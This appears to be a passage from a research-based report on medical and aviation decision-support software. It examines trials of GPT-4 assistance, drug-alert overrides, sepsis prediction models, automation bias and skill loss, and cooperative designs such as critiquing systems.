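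Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested whether a language model helps physicians with treatment and other choices. Between November 2023 and April 2024, they gave each of 92 American physicians up to five written cases and randomly assigned half to use GPT-4 alongside their normal references. The cases unfolded in stages, and physicians could not change earlier answers. Expert panels had agreed in advance which answers deserved credit.

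| Questions | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 | Adjusted difference (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.0 per cent | 35.7 per cent | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Management decisions | 40.5 per cent | 33.4 per cent | 6.1 points (2.5 to 9.7) |
| Diagnostic decisions | 56.8 per cent | 45.8 per cent | 12.1 points (3.1 to 21.0) |

*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), the trial's preprint, explains that the panels credited every reasonable answer they could think of, so nobody was likely to list them all. The low scores therefore do not mean that the physicians gave poor care. Graders did not deduct marks for wrong answers, which favoured long responses. After the researchers adjusted for length, the benefit of GPT-4 fell to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). In a separate rating of potential harm, the share of responses that could have led to severe harm was similar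 with GPT-4 (7.7 per cent) and without it (7.5 per cent).

In the same team's earlier trial on diagnosis, also with GPT-4, the model improved physicians' scores by only 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8. It is tempting to conclude that language models help more with treatment than with diagnosis, but the evidence for that is weak. If we treat the two scales as comparable, the standard errors implied by the intervals are about 1.9 and 3.1 points. The difference between the two results is then

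4.5 ± 1.96 × √(1.9² + 3.1²) = 4.5 ± 7.1

which easily includes zero. Within the management trial itself, the estimated benefit was larger for diagnostic questions than for management ones, though those intervals overlap too. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review that compares the two trials, suggests that the tasks, the scoring or the way physicians used the model could explain the contrast.

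The trials differ more clearly in how physicians compared with the model alone. On diagnosis, GPT-4 alone scored far above the physicians who used it. On management, it scored 43.7 per cent alone, almost the same as physicians with its help. There is therefore no sign that these physicians would have done better by adopting its answers, though the margin of uncertainty was about 8 points either way. Newer models may have changed this. Brodeur and colleagues also gave the management cases to o1-preview and reported a median score above 80 per cent, about twice GPT-4's. That result does not show how much a physician would gain from using the model.

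In a later study with real patients, published in 2025, Robert Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 patient visits to clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool built on GPT-4o that commented on their decisions as they worked, and others did not. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with the tool, so the benefit was again about as large for diagnosis as for treatment. OpenAI helped to run the study, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

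### Conditions for success, and some trials that failed

Automated insulin delivery works under unusually favourable conditions. The diagnosis is settled, patients and doctors agree on the target, and a sensor soon shows whether the dose was right. Warfarin dosing is similar, though feedback takes days instead of minutes. Antibiotic prompts also start after a doctor has made the diagnosis, while an expert panel has settled how much risk to accept. Under these conditions, the values built into the software are less likely to conflict with the user's, and someone can detect a wrong choice before it does much harm.

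The same conditions make it easier for a trial to succeed, as they did for the dosing aids in the McMaster reviews. With frequent glucose readings, a trial could detect a benefit in 36 patients, whereas one that counted heart attacks or strokes would need thousands.

Trials in which aids failed give some support to the idea that conditions matter. In 2002 Martin Eccles and colleagues reported on software that advised doctors in 60 English general practices about asthma and angina. The patients already had a diagnosis, but the advice covered many choices over a long illness, with no single result to aim at. The software changed neither the doctors' care nor the patients' health. However, doctors seldom used it, which alone could explain the failure.

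Diagnosing a condition is not enough if doctors don't know how to treat it. In 2021 Perry Wilson and colleagues tested an alert for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that shows up in blood tests. The trial included 6,030 patients at six American hospitals, and the alert also suggested orders. Within 14 days, 21.3 per cent of patients with alerts and 20.9 per cent of those without had worse kidney injury, needed dialysis or died. Doctors have no treatment that reverses most cases, so knowing about the condition gave them little to act on.

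NICE-SUGAR, a trial of insulin in intensive care published in 2009, is harder to reconcile with the conditions because it seemed to meet all of them. Many hospitals had adopted a strict glucose target after an earlier trial favoured it. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,000 patients to that target or a looser one, and staff in both groups adjusted insulin using an online algorithm. The strict target produced lower glucose, but 27.5 per cent of patients assigned to it died within 90 days, compared with 24.9 per cent of the others. Since both groups used an algorithm, the trial is evidence against the target, not against computing doses. But software that met the strict target perfectly would have harmed patients, and staff could not have detected the harm from glucose readings.

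## Field studies and surveys: how aids are used once installed

In trials, researchers usually watch an aid closely and for a limited time. Once a hospital installs one, staff may use it for years without anyone checking whether its output is right or whether they act on it. Studies of installed aids rarely assign patients at random, so they provide weaker evidence of cause and effect than trials do. But they have uncovered problems that trials missed, affecting both diagnosis and the choice of action. For example, some doctors dismiss nearly every warning, and some prediction software performs much worse than its maker claimed.

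### Drug alerts that prescribers override

Most doctors in the INSPIRE trial kept the antibiotic they had ordered when a prompt advised against it. Doctors often override other drug alerts too. A typical alert interrupts a doctor who has just ordered a drug and warns her of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unsuitable dose. She can change the order, or override the alert and give a reason. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that prescribers overrode between 46 and 96 per cent of alerts. The most common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before.

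In many of these studies, pharmacists or physicians checked overrides against the patient's chart and published guidelines, and judged between 29 and 100 per cent of them appropriate. National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises a study of 157,483 alerts in which reviewers judged 53 per cent of overrides appropriate. The figure was 92 per cent for allergy alerts but only 12 per cent for advice about patients with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode about 53 per cent of all alerts, so roughly one alert in four (0.53 × 0.47) was wrongly overridden.

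Inappropriate overrides can be dangerous even where they are uncommon. HealthLeaders describes a study of 2,448 overrides in the intensive care units of an American hospital, where reviewers judged 81.6 per cent appropriate. The inappropriate ones were six times as likely to be associated with actual or potential harm from a drug. If *h* is the rate of harm after an appropriate override, the inappropriate ones account for

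(0.184 × 6*h*) / (0.184 × 6*h* + 0.816 × *h*) = 0.57

or more than half of the harm, although they were fewer than a fifth of the overrides.

False alarms help explain why doctors miss the important warnings. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, found that prescribers at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9 per cent of the 101,492 allergy alerts they received in 2023. Only about one alert in ten concerned the exact drug listed as an allergy, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70 per cent of cases the patient had already received the drug in question, and in 52 per cent they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Doctors told the researchers that they often expected an alert and picked a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default. Prescribers overrode 98.5 per cent of alerts about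 potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for milder ones.

Masud and colleagues suggest that software could hide between 52 and 70 per cent of these alerts, perhaps safely, because the patient seems to tolerate the drug. Hiding them may not be enough. Prescribers accepted only 1,074 alerts that year. Even if software hid 52 per cent of alerts and none of the accepted ones, the acceptance rate would rise only from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent, unless prescribers started reading alerts again because there were fewer of them.

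Doctors do accept some alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that they accepted 40 per cent of drug interaction warnings in primary care practices that had screened out the less important ones. The more recent *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Prescribers accepted 1,479 of these 2,361 alerts, or 63 per cent. They accepted 40 per cent when the patient had a previous record of such painkillers and 96 per cent (912 of 949) when there was none. The alerts gave prescribers a fact they probably didn't know, and they had less reason to discount it when the patient had never taken the drug.

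Alerts can also be wrong, so a doctor who followed every one would make mistakes too. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists checked 647 alerts, nearly all of them marked as highly severe, and found that 17.3 per cent were incorrect or lacked good evidence. For example, 28 warned of dangerous potassium levels from products that contain very little potassium.

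### Sepsis warnings

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs in response to an infection. It can kill within days, and early antibiotics improve the chance of survival, so many hospitals use software that estimates each patient's risk and alerts staff when it is high. These alerts are front-end support because they help identify what is wrong, and staff decide what to do.

Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, included a model for predicting sepsis in its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published a thorough test. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than one without. Guessing would give 0.5, and a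 perfect model would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

At a score that Epic considered suitable for alerts, the model flagged 6,971 stays. Only 843 of these (12 per cent) involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent of the total. Doctors were already treating many of the patients it flagged, and only 183 of the sepsis cases it caught involved patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would therefore have had to respond to about 38 flagged patients (6,971 / 183) to find one whose treatment the alert might have sped up.

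The model's accuracy also depended partly on what doctors had already done. Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, reported in 2024 that its scores were little better than guessing when they counted only scores produced before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture. A doctor's order helps predict who has sepsis, but a warning based on it repeats what the doctor already suspects. These results apply to the original model. In 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled it, changing its definition of sepsis and the data it used, and had advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients.

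A study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed and installed in five hospitals, was more encouraging. Roy Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before anyone had given antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than if nobody did. In a companion study, clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of alerts and confirmed 38 per cent of those they evaluated.

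The two results are compatible, because Wong and colleagues measured how accurate a model was, while Adams and colleagues measured what happened when staff responded quickly to a correct alert. The TREWS study leaves out patients whom the system missed and the time staff spent on false alarms. It also did not randomize which alerts received a quick response. A ward with enough nurses to answer an alert within three hours probably does other things faster too, and doctors may be quicker to confirm sepsis when it is obvious and easier to treat. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the system, which Bayesian Health now sells.

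The best evidence that sepsis alerts can save lives comes from a much simpler aid. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues introduced an alert in 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia, in random order, and reported the results in late 2024. The alert used a score that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered consciousness, an equal weighting like that of Dawes's improper models. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15 per cent lower with the alert, after adjustment for time and other factors. A hospital may therefore gain more from ensuring that staff respond to a simple warning than from buying a more sophisticated one.

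### Mammography software in routine use

American regulators approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammograms in 1998. It marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check, and most American screening centres eventually adopted it, partly because insurers paid extra for its use. Two large studies later found little benefit.

Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which had installed the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women who received a clear result fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The number of cancers found barely changed. Taken at face value, the figures amount to one more cancer found and about 600 more false alarms for every 20,000 women screened, though the extra cancer could be due to chance.

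Radiologists in that study might have needed more time to learn to use the marks, and their centres used film. Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) therefore looked at 625,625 digital mammograms taken between 2003 and 2009. Radiologists performed no better with the software. Among the 107 who had read mammograms both with and without it, sensitivity was lower with it. Automation bias could explain the lower sensitivity if radiologists dismissed shadows that the software had not marked. The study did not test this, and centres with the software may have differed in other ways.

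Current software learns from large numbers of past mammograms instead of relying on features that engineers specified, and it can score a whole examination as well as mark spots. In the MASAI trial, such software helped radiologists find more cancers. A German study by Nora Eisemann and colleagues (2025) suggests that the benefit extends to ordinary practice. It covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, where radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination.

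| Study | Years of screening | Cancers found per 1,000 without software | Cancers found per 1,000 with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues | 1998–2002 | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Lehman and colleagues | 2003–2009 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Eisemann and colleagues | 2021–2023 | 5.7 | 6.7 |

In Germany, radiologists recalled slightly fewer women when they used the software than when they did not. They chose when to use it, so the two groups of women may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments did not remove. Still, the results differ greatly from those of the earlier studies. The old and new programs support the same half of the decision, so that cannot explain why the old ones failed and the new ones seem to work, and a difference in accuracy is a more likely reason.

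### Over-reliance, in prescribing and diagnosis

Doctors who override most alerts can still follow other advice too readily. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, tested this in a simulation with 26 British general practitioners (GPs). Each GP prescribed for 20 invented patients, then saw the software's advice and could change the prescription. The advice was deliberately wrong in 30 per cent of cases.

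The advice corrected 13.1 per cent of the 520 prescriptions and spoiled 5.2 per cent, a net gain of 7.9 percentage points. In whole numbers, the GPs started with 262 correct prescriptions, gained 68 and lost 27:

262 + 68 − 27 = 303

Their accuracy therefore rose from 50.4 to 58.3 per cent, but the advice spoiled about two prescriptions for every five it corrected.

Bad advice was almost as likely to overturn a GP's correct answer as good advice was to correct a mistake. The advice was right for 364 prescriptions and wrong for 156. If the GPs' first answers were equally accurate in both groups, good advice corrected 38 per cent of their mistakes (68 of about 181), and bad advice overturned 34 per cent of their correct answers (27 of about 79). At those rates, the same advice would make a more accurate GP worse overall. One who was right 80 per cent of the time would gain about 5 percentage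 points from good advice (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.38) and lose about 8 from bad advice (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.34). Goddard chose fairly difficult cases, which left many mistakes to correct, and had few volunteers.

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, had earlier reviewed research on over-reliance in several fields. When they pooled the suitable studies, they found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 per cent compared with no advice. They listed several features that might reduce the problem, including showing the software's confidence level and providing information instead of a recommendation, which is again an argument for front-end support.

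In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed 40 studies in which people could have done the task by hand and checked the automation's output. Many human factors researchers believed that automation bias arises only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera also found it in people doing a single task, typically when the task involved diagnosis rather than monitoring and the automation's output was hard to verify.

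A doctor can check some recommendations quickly, for example by looking for an allergy in the chart when the software proposes penicillin. The better an aid is at combining many cues, the harder its assessment is to check. To check an 18 per cent probability of a heart attack, she has to weigh the patient's age, symptoms, ECG and troponin again, which is the work the software was meant to save her.

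Lyell and Coiera classified tasks but did not compare assessments with recommendations, so their review does not show that front-end support is more dangerous. Only six of the 40 studies came from health care, and few used a control group to test for automation bias. Simple drug alerts can also cause over-reliance. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, medical students missed more prescribing errors when the software failed to flag them than when they had no software, and many acted on false alerts. Neither interruptions nor more complex cases made the bias worse. However, correct alerts greatly reduced errors.

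Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent, and that of inexperienced ones from 80 to 20 per cent. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, an error rate that a hospital would probably notice.

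*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of real patients' heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in about a quarter of cases, and about 10 per cent of cases led to unnecessary treatment, even though the computer had supplied only a diagnosis. People may also be unaware that an aid has misled them. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a 2023 experiment in which nearly half of the errors clinicians made with AI were associated with its misleading output, yet the clinicians denied that it had misled them.

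### Loss of skill after AI arrives

An aid could also weaken the skill its user needs when the aid is wrong or unavailable. The best-known clinical evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspected ones on the live video. Four Polish centres introduced such software in late 2021 but continued to do some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

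| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4 per cent |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4 per cent |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3 per cent |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a real loss of skill within three months would be alarming.

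The design cannot rule out other explanations. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The patients may also have changed. Both explanations are more plausible because, as the last row of the table shows, doctors using AI found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, whereas AI has usually raised detection in randomized trials. This 3-point shortfall could be due to chance. The study also cannot separate lost skill from lower effort, since doctors who expect the software to point out growths may search less when it is off. A better test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months, then compare all of them without it.

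A randomized experiment with 52 programmers gives some support to the worry, though it concerns learning a skill rather than losing one. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported in January 2026 that programmers who learned to use an unfamiliar software library with an AI assistant scored 50 per cent on a later test of understanding, while those who learned without one scored 67 per cent. A junior doctor who always sees the software's diagnosis first might likewise never learn enough to correct it.

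### What physicians and the public accept

Surveys show which aids people say they want, but these may not be the aids that help them. In 1981 Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe published a study of physicians' attitudes to computer programs that advise on patients. *Anticipating the Second Decade*, by Shortliffe and Clancey, lists the six features that the physicians rated most important. The first was that a program should be able to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions. It should also be portable and flexible, display an understanding of its own medical knowledge, make tests and treatments more cost-efficient, learn from experts and display common sense.

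The physicians' first demand covered treatment as well as diagnosis, so they did not ask for programs that only diagnosed. They wanted to be able to judge the advice on both. Later experiments suggest that an explanation may not be enough for this. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, for example, the highlighted X-rays did not reliably protect clinicians from biased diagnoses.

People affected by a decision may prefer to divide the work differently. Barysė and Sarel (2023), in *Algorithms in the court*, asked 269 Lithuanians which of five levels of automation, from none to full, would make court verdicts fairest at each of the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished. For gathering information, 40 per cent chose the middle level, at which a computer collects material and highlights what is relevant. For each later stage, only 17 to 21 per cent chose the middle level,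 and low automation was the most common choice.

On average, respondents preferred about half a level less automation for analysing information than for gathering it. Their preferences for analysing information, choosing a verdict and carrying it out did not differ significantly. They might therefore consider a court that used software to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, but left the sentence to the judge, little fairer than one that used software to rank the possible sentences.

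Lawyers wanted even less automation than other people did for carrying out a decision. Barysė and Sarel suggest that they may sincerely distrust it or want to protect their income. The survey used a convenience sample and general questions, in a country where judges did not use AI, so people might answer differently about software they had encountered. Respondents also rated fairness, and they could consider even an accurate risk estimate unfair.

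## Aids designed for cooperation: the experiments and the design principles

In hospitals with decision aids, some doctors dismiss nearly every warning and others follow wrong advice. More accurate software would reduce both problems, but designers can also change how the person and the software work together. In a cooperative design, the software still combines cues and works out consequences, while the person proposes an answer, compares alternatives or supplies facts the software lacks. Experiments in aviation, blood banks and clinics suggest that such designs can reduce errors, though they often take more time or effort.

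In *Cognitive Technologies*, Woods (1985) made an early argument for cooperative designs. He described expert programs that worked much like the "Greek Oracle" programs for medical diagnosis. The user collected facts for the program and was supposed to filter out its bad solutions, but it gave her little help in doing so. She was responsible for the outcome, but in practice she could only accept or reject the solution. Woods expected people in this position either to find reasons to reject everything or to stop judging for themselves. He proposed that users treat a program's output as evidence for their own decision, like a witness's testimony, and that designers measure how well the person and the program perform together.

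### Planning a route around a storm

A team led by Philip Smith at Ohio State University built a flight-planning program to test such ideas. Pilots interviewed for the project were generally happy for a computer to suggest a route, but they also wanted to ask it "what if" questions (Smith, Layton and McCoy, 1990, *Enroute Flight Planning*). The program therefore let a pilot sketch a route on a weather map, then calculated the best altitudes, the fuel use and the arrival time.

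Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, randomly assigned 30 airline pilots to three versions of the program. The first only let pilots sketch routes. The second also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The third had all these features and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. Each pilot thought aloud while handling four flights.

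| Result | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the computer's route on the first flight | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Worked out routes on more than one side of the storm on the third flight | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Took the poor eastern route on the third flight | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

All the routes that pilots chose on the first flight were reasonable, but most pilots who only sketched stayed farther from the storm. To draw the route one leg at a time, they had to zoom in on the point where it passed close to the bad weather, and there they began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Pilots who saw the computer's finished route mostly checked it on a national map and never looked closely at that point.

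The computer's suggestions helped on the second flight. A northern route had tailwinds, but four of the ten pilots who only sketched went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel. Three of these ten pilots had not looked at the winds.

On the third flight, the program suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms in Texas that could easily grow and merge, because it treated forecasts as certain. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call this kind of weakness brittleness and attribute it to designers' inability to anticipate every situation. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically given the suggestion took the eastern route, compared with one of the ten who only sketched routes. Chance could easily produce that difference (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.30), so the pilots' comments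 are better evidence of what went wrong than the counts.

Nine of the ten pilots with automatic suggestions worked out an alternative, so they did not accept the suggestions blindly. But several rejected the western route for a single fault, moderate turbulence late in the flight, and fell back on the suggested eastern route, which they examined less strictly. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. The early suggestion had become the default, and pilots took it if they found anything wrong with the alternative.

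The suggestion also depended on the limits set for turbulence and rain. By default, the program looked for a route with neither and suggested the eastern one. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, it suggested the western one.

Making people do the work themselves did not guarantee a good plan. One pilot who only sketched chose the eastern route by picking each leg separately, without comparing whole routes. Another flew all the way around the storm and used 24 per cent more fuel than he needed to. Layton and colleagues therefore proposed that the computer keep suggesting routes, but show the best one on each side of a storm, so that the pilot would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They warned that pilots might then consider only those routes.

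On the fourth flight, a northern route was slightly faster and used about 2 per cent less fuel, but a third of the pilots went south to stay clear of an unpredictable storm. The pilots weighed speed and fuel against the storm risk differently, and neither choice was wrong, which is a reason to let pilots compare alternatives even when the computer recommends one.

### Support before the emergency

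Smith's program came into use only once there was a problem. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested whether software could help earlier, while a pilot was still assessing the situation. In a simulator, 32 professional pilots chose where to land when they could not reach their destination.

All the pilots had a table of nearby airports with weather, runways and fuel. Eight had only this table, and eight also received up to three recommended airports once the emergency began. Another eight had continuous support, which highlighted possible problems at each airport throughout the flight but never recommended one. The last eight had continuous support and then recommendations. The recommendations came from a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand, so the results do not depend on a particular AI model.

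In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the software recommended nearby Hanover. It did not account for other Hamburg flights also diverting to Hanover and filling it up. Six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight without AI. Four pilots who had only continuous support did the same, as did three who had both continuous support and recommendations.

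The difference between recommendations alone and no AI was statistically significant. The comparison between recommendations with and without continuous support is more relevant, but a split of 6 to 3 in groups of eight could easily be due to chance. The study therefore shows that recommendations can stop pilots thinking of things the software leaves out, but gives only weak evidence that continuous support prevents this.

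Continuous support also had a problem, because the software marked slightly wet runways in red, including those at Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots judged the runways safe but found the red hard to ignore. Like an alarm, the warning depended on a threshold that someone had chosen, and a badly chosen threshold misled pilots even without a recommendation.

Combining continuous support with recommendations may also save time. In a medical emergency over the sea, pilots with both decided 82 seconds sooner on average than pilots with recommendations alone, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Many of the pilots with both had already picked Casablanca for an urgent landing, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots who had not prepared had to check the recommendation first. Preparation did not speed up the decision when Hamburg closed, because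 pilots had planned for an urgent landing and the closure did not require one.

### Software that comments on the person's answer

Critiquing keeps the person more involved, because she decides first and the software then comments on her decision. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a critiquing program for blood banks. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist may have to find out which antibodies in the patient's blood would attack donated red cells. She mixes the patient's serum with test cells that carry known markers. If a cell with a certain marker shows no reaction, she can usually rule out the antibody to that marker. But a weak antibody may not react visibly, and one antibody can hide another.

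The technologist marked her conclusions on the screen much as she would on paper. AIDA checked for mistakes, such as ruling out an antibody without enough evidence or finishing without a necessary check, and explained any it found. Across four test cases, technologists with the critiquing program misdiagnosed significantly less often than a group with no decision support (p < 0.000005).

A program may do well on cases its designers foresaw and badly on others, so the team included a case beyond AIDA's competence. In a fuller account published in 1999, they reported that the critiquing group made no misdiagnoses on cases the program's knowledge covered. On the case beyond AIDA's competence, this group did no worse than the control group and apparently somewhat better. One likely reason is that a critiquing program can detect a skipped check without knowing the answer. The technologist also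 had her own solution to compare with the program's comments. But the control group had no aid, so this experiment does not show that critiquing works better than a program that simply gives its answer.

Critiquing seems to suit slow work best, since the software has to wait for the person. *Critiquing* (1996), a doctoral thesis, tried to adapt the method to emergency treatment of injuries. Its program, TraumaTIQ, commented on a physician's plan during treatment, to catch errors before anyone acted on them. TraumaTIQ's assessments of the plans helped predict how human judges rated the same cases. This suggests that its comments were sensible, but it isn't evidence that they would improve care.

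The Nairobi study by Korom and colleagues is by far the largest test of critiquing in practice. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics, ran it with OpenAI. The tool, AI Consult, reviewed the electronic record as a clinician filled it in, but the clinician still made every decision. The tool showed a green light if it found no problem, a yellow light for advice the clinician could choose to read, and a red light for a possible danger the clinician had to look at before continuing.

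Clinicians who had the tool made fewer errors and also seem to have learned from it. Over time, their first entries set off fewer red warnings. At first, clinicians left many red warnings unresolved. Penda then coached staff and monitored how they responded, so the benefit did not come from the software alone. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups. The physicians who judged the errors worked from the written records, so part of the drop in errors could reflect better notes.

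### Evidence for and against a hypothesis

A critiquing system responds after the user has made a decision, but software can also help while the user is still considering several possibilities. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which aids stop recommending answers and instead give evidence for and against hypotheses the user chooses. A doctor who suspected a heart attack could see which findings supported it and which counted against it, then check acid reflux the same way. Miller argued that a recommendation with an explanation mainly helps users understand the machine's answer, whereas they need to compare the answers they are considering.

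One way to calculate such evidence is to give each cue a weight:

weight = log₂ [P(cue | hypothesis) / P(cue | other explanations)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Each +1 doubles the odds and each −1 halves them. Suppose a raised troponin is eight times as common in heart attacks as in other causes of chest pain, and pain on pressing the chest is only a quarter as common. Their weights are +3 and −2, which add up to +1. If the odds of a heart attack were 1 to 4 before these findings, they are now 2 to 4, and the probability has risen from 20 to 33 per cent. Adding the weights assumes, as the Leeds program did, that the findings are independent, which is doubtful. But the doctor can see from the weights that one finding supports a heart attack and the other counts against it, which the probability alone would not show.

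In 2024 Thao Le, Miller and colleagues tested this approach with people who estimated house prices. Participants who saw evidence for and against each price category were more accurate than those who received a recommendation. They followed the model less often when it was wrong, but also rejected it slightly more often when it was right. This supports Miller's proposal, but the participants were not experts and a wrong answer harmed nobody. An aid of this kind also still needs some way to suggest missing possibilities, because a doctor who never thinks of a blood clot in the lung will not ask for the evidence about it.

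### Who gives an opinion first

Critiquing requires the person to commit to an answer before she sees the software's. That should keep the software's answer from swaying her, but it could also make her defend her own. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice, including asking for a decision first. These methods reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but participants disliked the ones that worked best.

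Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied how the timing of AI advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They were no slower overall. Answering first made the radiologists more independent, which is useful only if they are good at recognising the AI's errors.

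*From Tool to Teammate*, the 2025 trial of GPT-4 with instructions for working with a doctor, found no clear advantage to having either the AI or the clinician go first. Clinicians scored 3 percentage points higher when the AI went first, but the difference could be due to chance. The AI's comments on where the two assessments differed, which both groups received, may have mattered more than the order. The model alone scored about 90 per cent, so following it was usually a good policy, and the trial therefore provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

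Order can affect the software too. A language model that is given the clinician's diagnosis may be biased towards it, which would make its output a poor second opinion. Designers can avoid this by having the model assess the case before it receives her diagnosis, even if it displays its assessment only afterwards.

### An aid for diagnosing blood clots in the lung

An aid designed for cooperation need not give the clinician more work. *Application of human factors to improve usability of clinical decision support* (Carayon, Hoonakker and colleagues, 2020) reports the design of an aid for diagnosing pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Doctors usually estimate the risk with a scoring rule before deciding whether to order a blood test or a scan. The aid filled in parts of the score from the patient's record, calculated the risk and recommended the next step in the diagnosis.

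In a simulation, 32 emergency physicians used both this aid and MDCalc, a website with similar calculators. With the aid, they made appropriate decisions in 94 per cent of cases and took 96 seconds per case, compared with 84 per cent and 117 seconds with MDCalc. They also reported a lower workload with the aid. This supports automating the collection and combination of cues, but the aid also recommended a step, so the study cannot show which feature improved the decisions. The designers tested their own product, and doctors on a real ward would first have to open it.

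Another project on the same condition shows how hard it can be to make doctors reason explicitly. *Nudging Health Care Providers' Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* describes a prototype with a prompt about Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a probability as new findings arrive. The designers removed the prompt after feedback from six emergency clinicians suggested that users would not take the time for it.

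### Six principles and what they cost

These experiments and the earlier evidence support six principles for designing an aid, some much more strongly than others. All six have drawbacks.

People should supply the cues that machines cannot detect, as Einhorn's pathologists did for his formulas. A nurse can notice that a patient seems confused, and a pilot can guess that other flights will divert to the same airport. Entering such facts takes time, so Carayon's aid collected everything it could from the record. People may also disagree about what they see, and the software's output may simply reflect a doctor's own suspicion, as it partly did with Epic's sepsis model.

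An aid should show the cues beside its combined estimate, so that the user can spot one that is wrong or missing. In Layton and colleagues' first flight, for example, pilots who saw the route close up began to question the forecast. But Manzey's experiment showed that people do not always consider the cues displayed to them. More information also takes longer to read, and some of Zhang and colleagues' pilots found the full table overwhelming. Designers therefore have to choose the few cues that could change the decision.

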